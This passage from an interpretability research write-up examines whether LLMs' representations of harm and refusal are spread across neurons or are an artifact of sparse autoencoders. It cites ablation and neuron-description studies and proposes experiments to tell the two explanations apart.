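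The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied, and tested the descriptions in two ways. In the first test, a language model given the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. The second, harder test was to ablate the neuron and replace it with activity simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that they estimated a simulation could repair.

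These results make it more plausible that someone could read a model's use of the concept of harm directly from its neurons, but 7.8% is still 320 neurons per layer, or 12,800 per token in a network with 40 layers. Later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold, so a researcher would have more to read in the larger model.

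These figures cover everything a model does with a token. A single behaviour can need far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 were enough to control one grammatical behaviour. For refusal, Li, Zhang and colleagues found between 48 and 130 neurons per model in their repeated search, which is probably an underestimate. They didn't use an SAE, so an SAE can't be why refusal involves more than one part in those models.

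Looking at neurons doesn't fully settle whether the spread lies in the model or in the tool, though. In the Qwen2.5-7B model that Xie and colleagues trained, refusal was spread across neurons but localized in one direction. Both descriptions are true of the model, and neither depends on a trained dictionary.

### Spread out but still readable

A concept is distributed if many parts of a model hold it, and unreadable if the parts that hold it have no meaning a person could describe. Some of the worry about distributed concepts comes from treating these as the same property, but either can occur without the other. For example, Orgad and colleagues removed at most one in 100,000 of a model's weights to stop harmful writing. Harmful writing is therefore localized by number of weights, but it is still unreadable because nobody has described what any of those weights means.

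A neuron can seem to mix unrelated concepts when it is judged only by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at what neurons contribute. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the Gospel of John. These subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron helps the model produce "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

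They then switched neurons off to see when a model would get a fact wrong. It usually took many neurons, so switching off only one would mostly have shown nothing. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so someone reading through them could see roughly how the model reached its answer, even though no single neuron held the answer.

Harmful intent might work like this too. A request for a methamphetamine recipe could activate neurons for illegal drugs, laboratory chemistry, police and warnings, and the model might judge the request from all of them without having a neuron for harm. Harmful intent would then be distributed but still quite easy to understand. However, Shone and Dunlap's result is about facts, and nobody has yet shown the same for harmful intent. Harm may be harder to interpret, because a fact such as who wrote a book has one correct answer,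 while harm covers very different subjects and can depend on how they combine. In Lindsey and colleagues' example of cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a researcher could read a neuron for each product and still miss the danger, which comes from using both.

The closest evidence on harm comes from the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates each one and what it contributes, without training on labeled examples, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

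DeepMind's single SAE features also did worse than a trained probe, and one possible reason was that the SAE was badly trained. The new result uses neurons, which don't depend on an SAE, so it slightly favors a spread in the model. The evidence is weak because a trained classifier also learns from the labels where a dataset draws the line between harmful and harmless, while the neurons were chosen by description, without those labels. The task was also to detect harmful text rather than harmful intent.

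Neurons are also easier than SAE features to compare when a model changes. An SAE trained on the original model may fit the fine-tuned one less well, which makes it harder to tell a change in the model from a poorer fit by the SAE. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, including in models with emergent misalignment, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had.

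### How to tell the two apart

The most direct experiment would vary only the SAE. Researchers could train SAEs of several sizes and seeds on one layer of one model, choose harm features by the same rule in each, and count how many they must ablate together before the model misjudges whether requests are harmful. If the number rose from 5 to 50 as the SAE grew, while the effect of ablating the whole set stayed the same, the number would mostly reflect the SAE. If it was 50 even in the smallest adequate SAE, the spread would be more likely to lie in the model.

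Agreement between SAEs would not be conclusive, because they all have a similar sparsity penalty and could split a concept in the same artificial way. If a search among neurons showed that disrupting the model's judgment of harm required changing many neurons, and that those neurons wrote in many directions, the spread could not come from an SAE. If they all wrote along one direction, harm would be distributed over neurons but compact in the residual stream, as refusal was in Qwen2.5-7B.

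Researchers also need to know whether the features on a list have different functions. Ablation alone can mislead them, because ablating a harm feature that fires only on questions will affect only questions, even if the feature carries the same information as one that fires on instructions. A better test is to add each feature's vector to the same neutral request, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* did with "the" and "whose". Features that shift the model's judgment of harm in the same way are probably fragments of one concept. If a drug feature and a fraud feature change later layers in clearly different ways, the model probably represents them separately.

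Finally, researchers could measure how much spread an SAE itself produces. They could build artificial activations in which harm lies along exactly one direction, mix in topics and request styles as varied as real ones, and train an SAE on the result. If a sparse probe then needed about 20 features to detect harm, a count of 20 in Gemma would be no evidence that Gemma spreads harm across features. If the probe needed only one or two, the SAE would be a much less likely explanation for Gemma's count.
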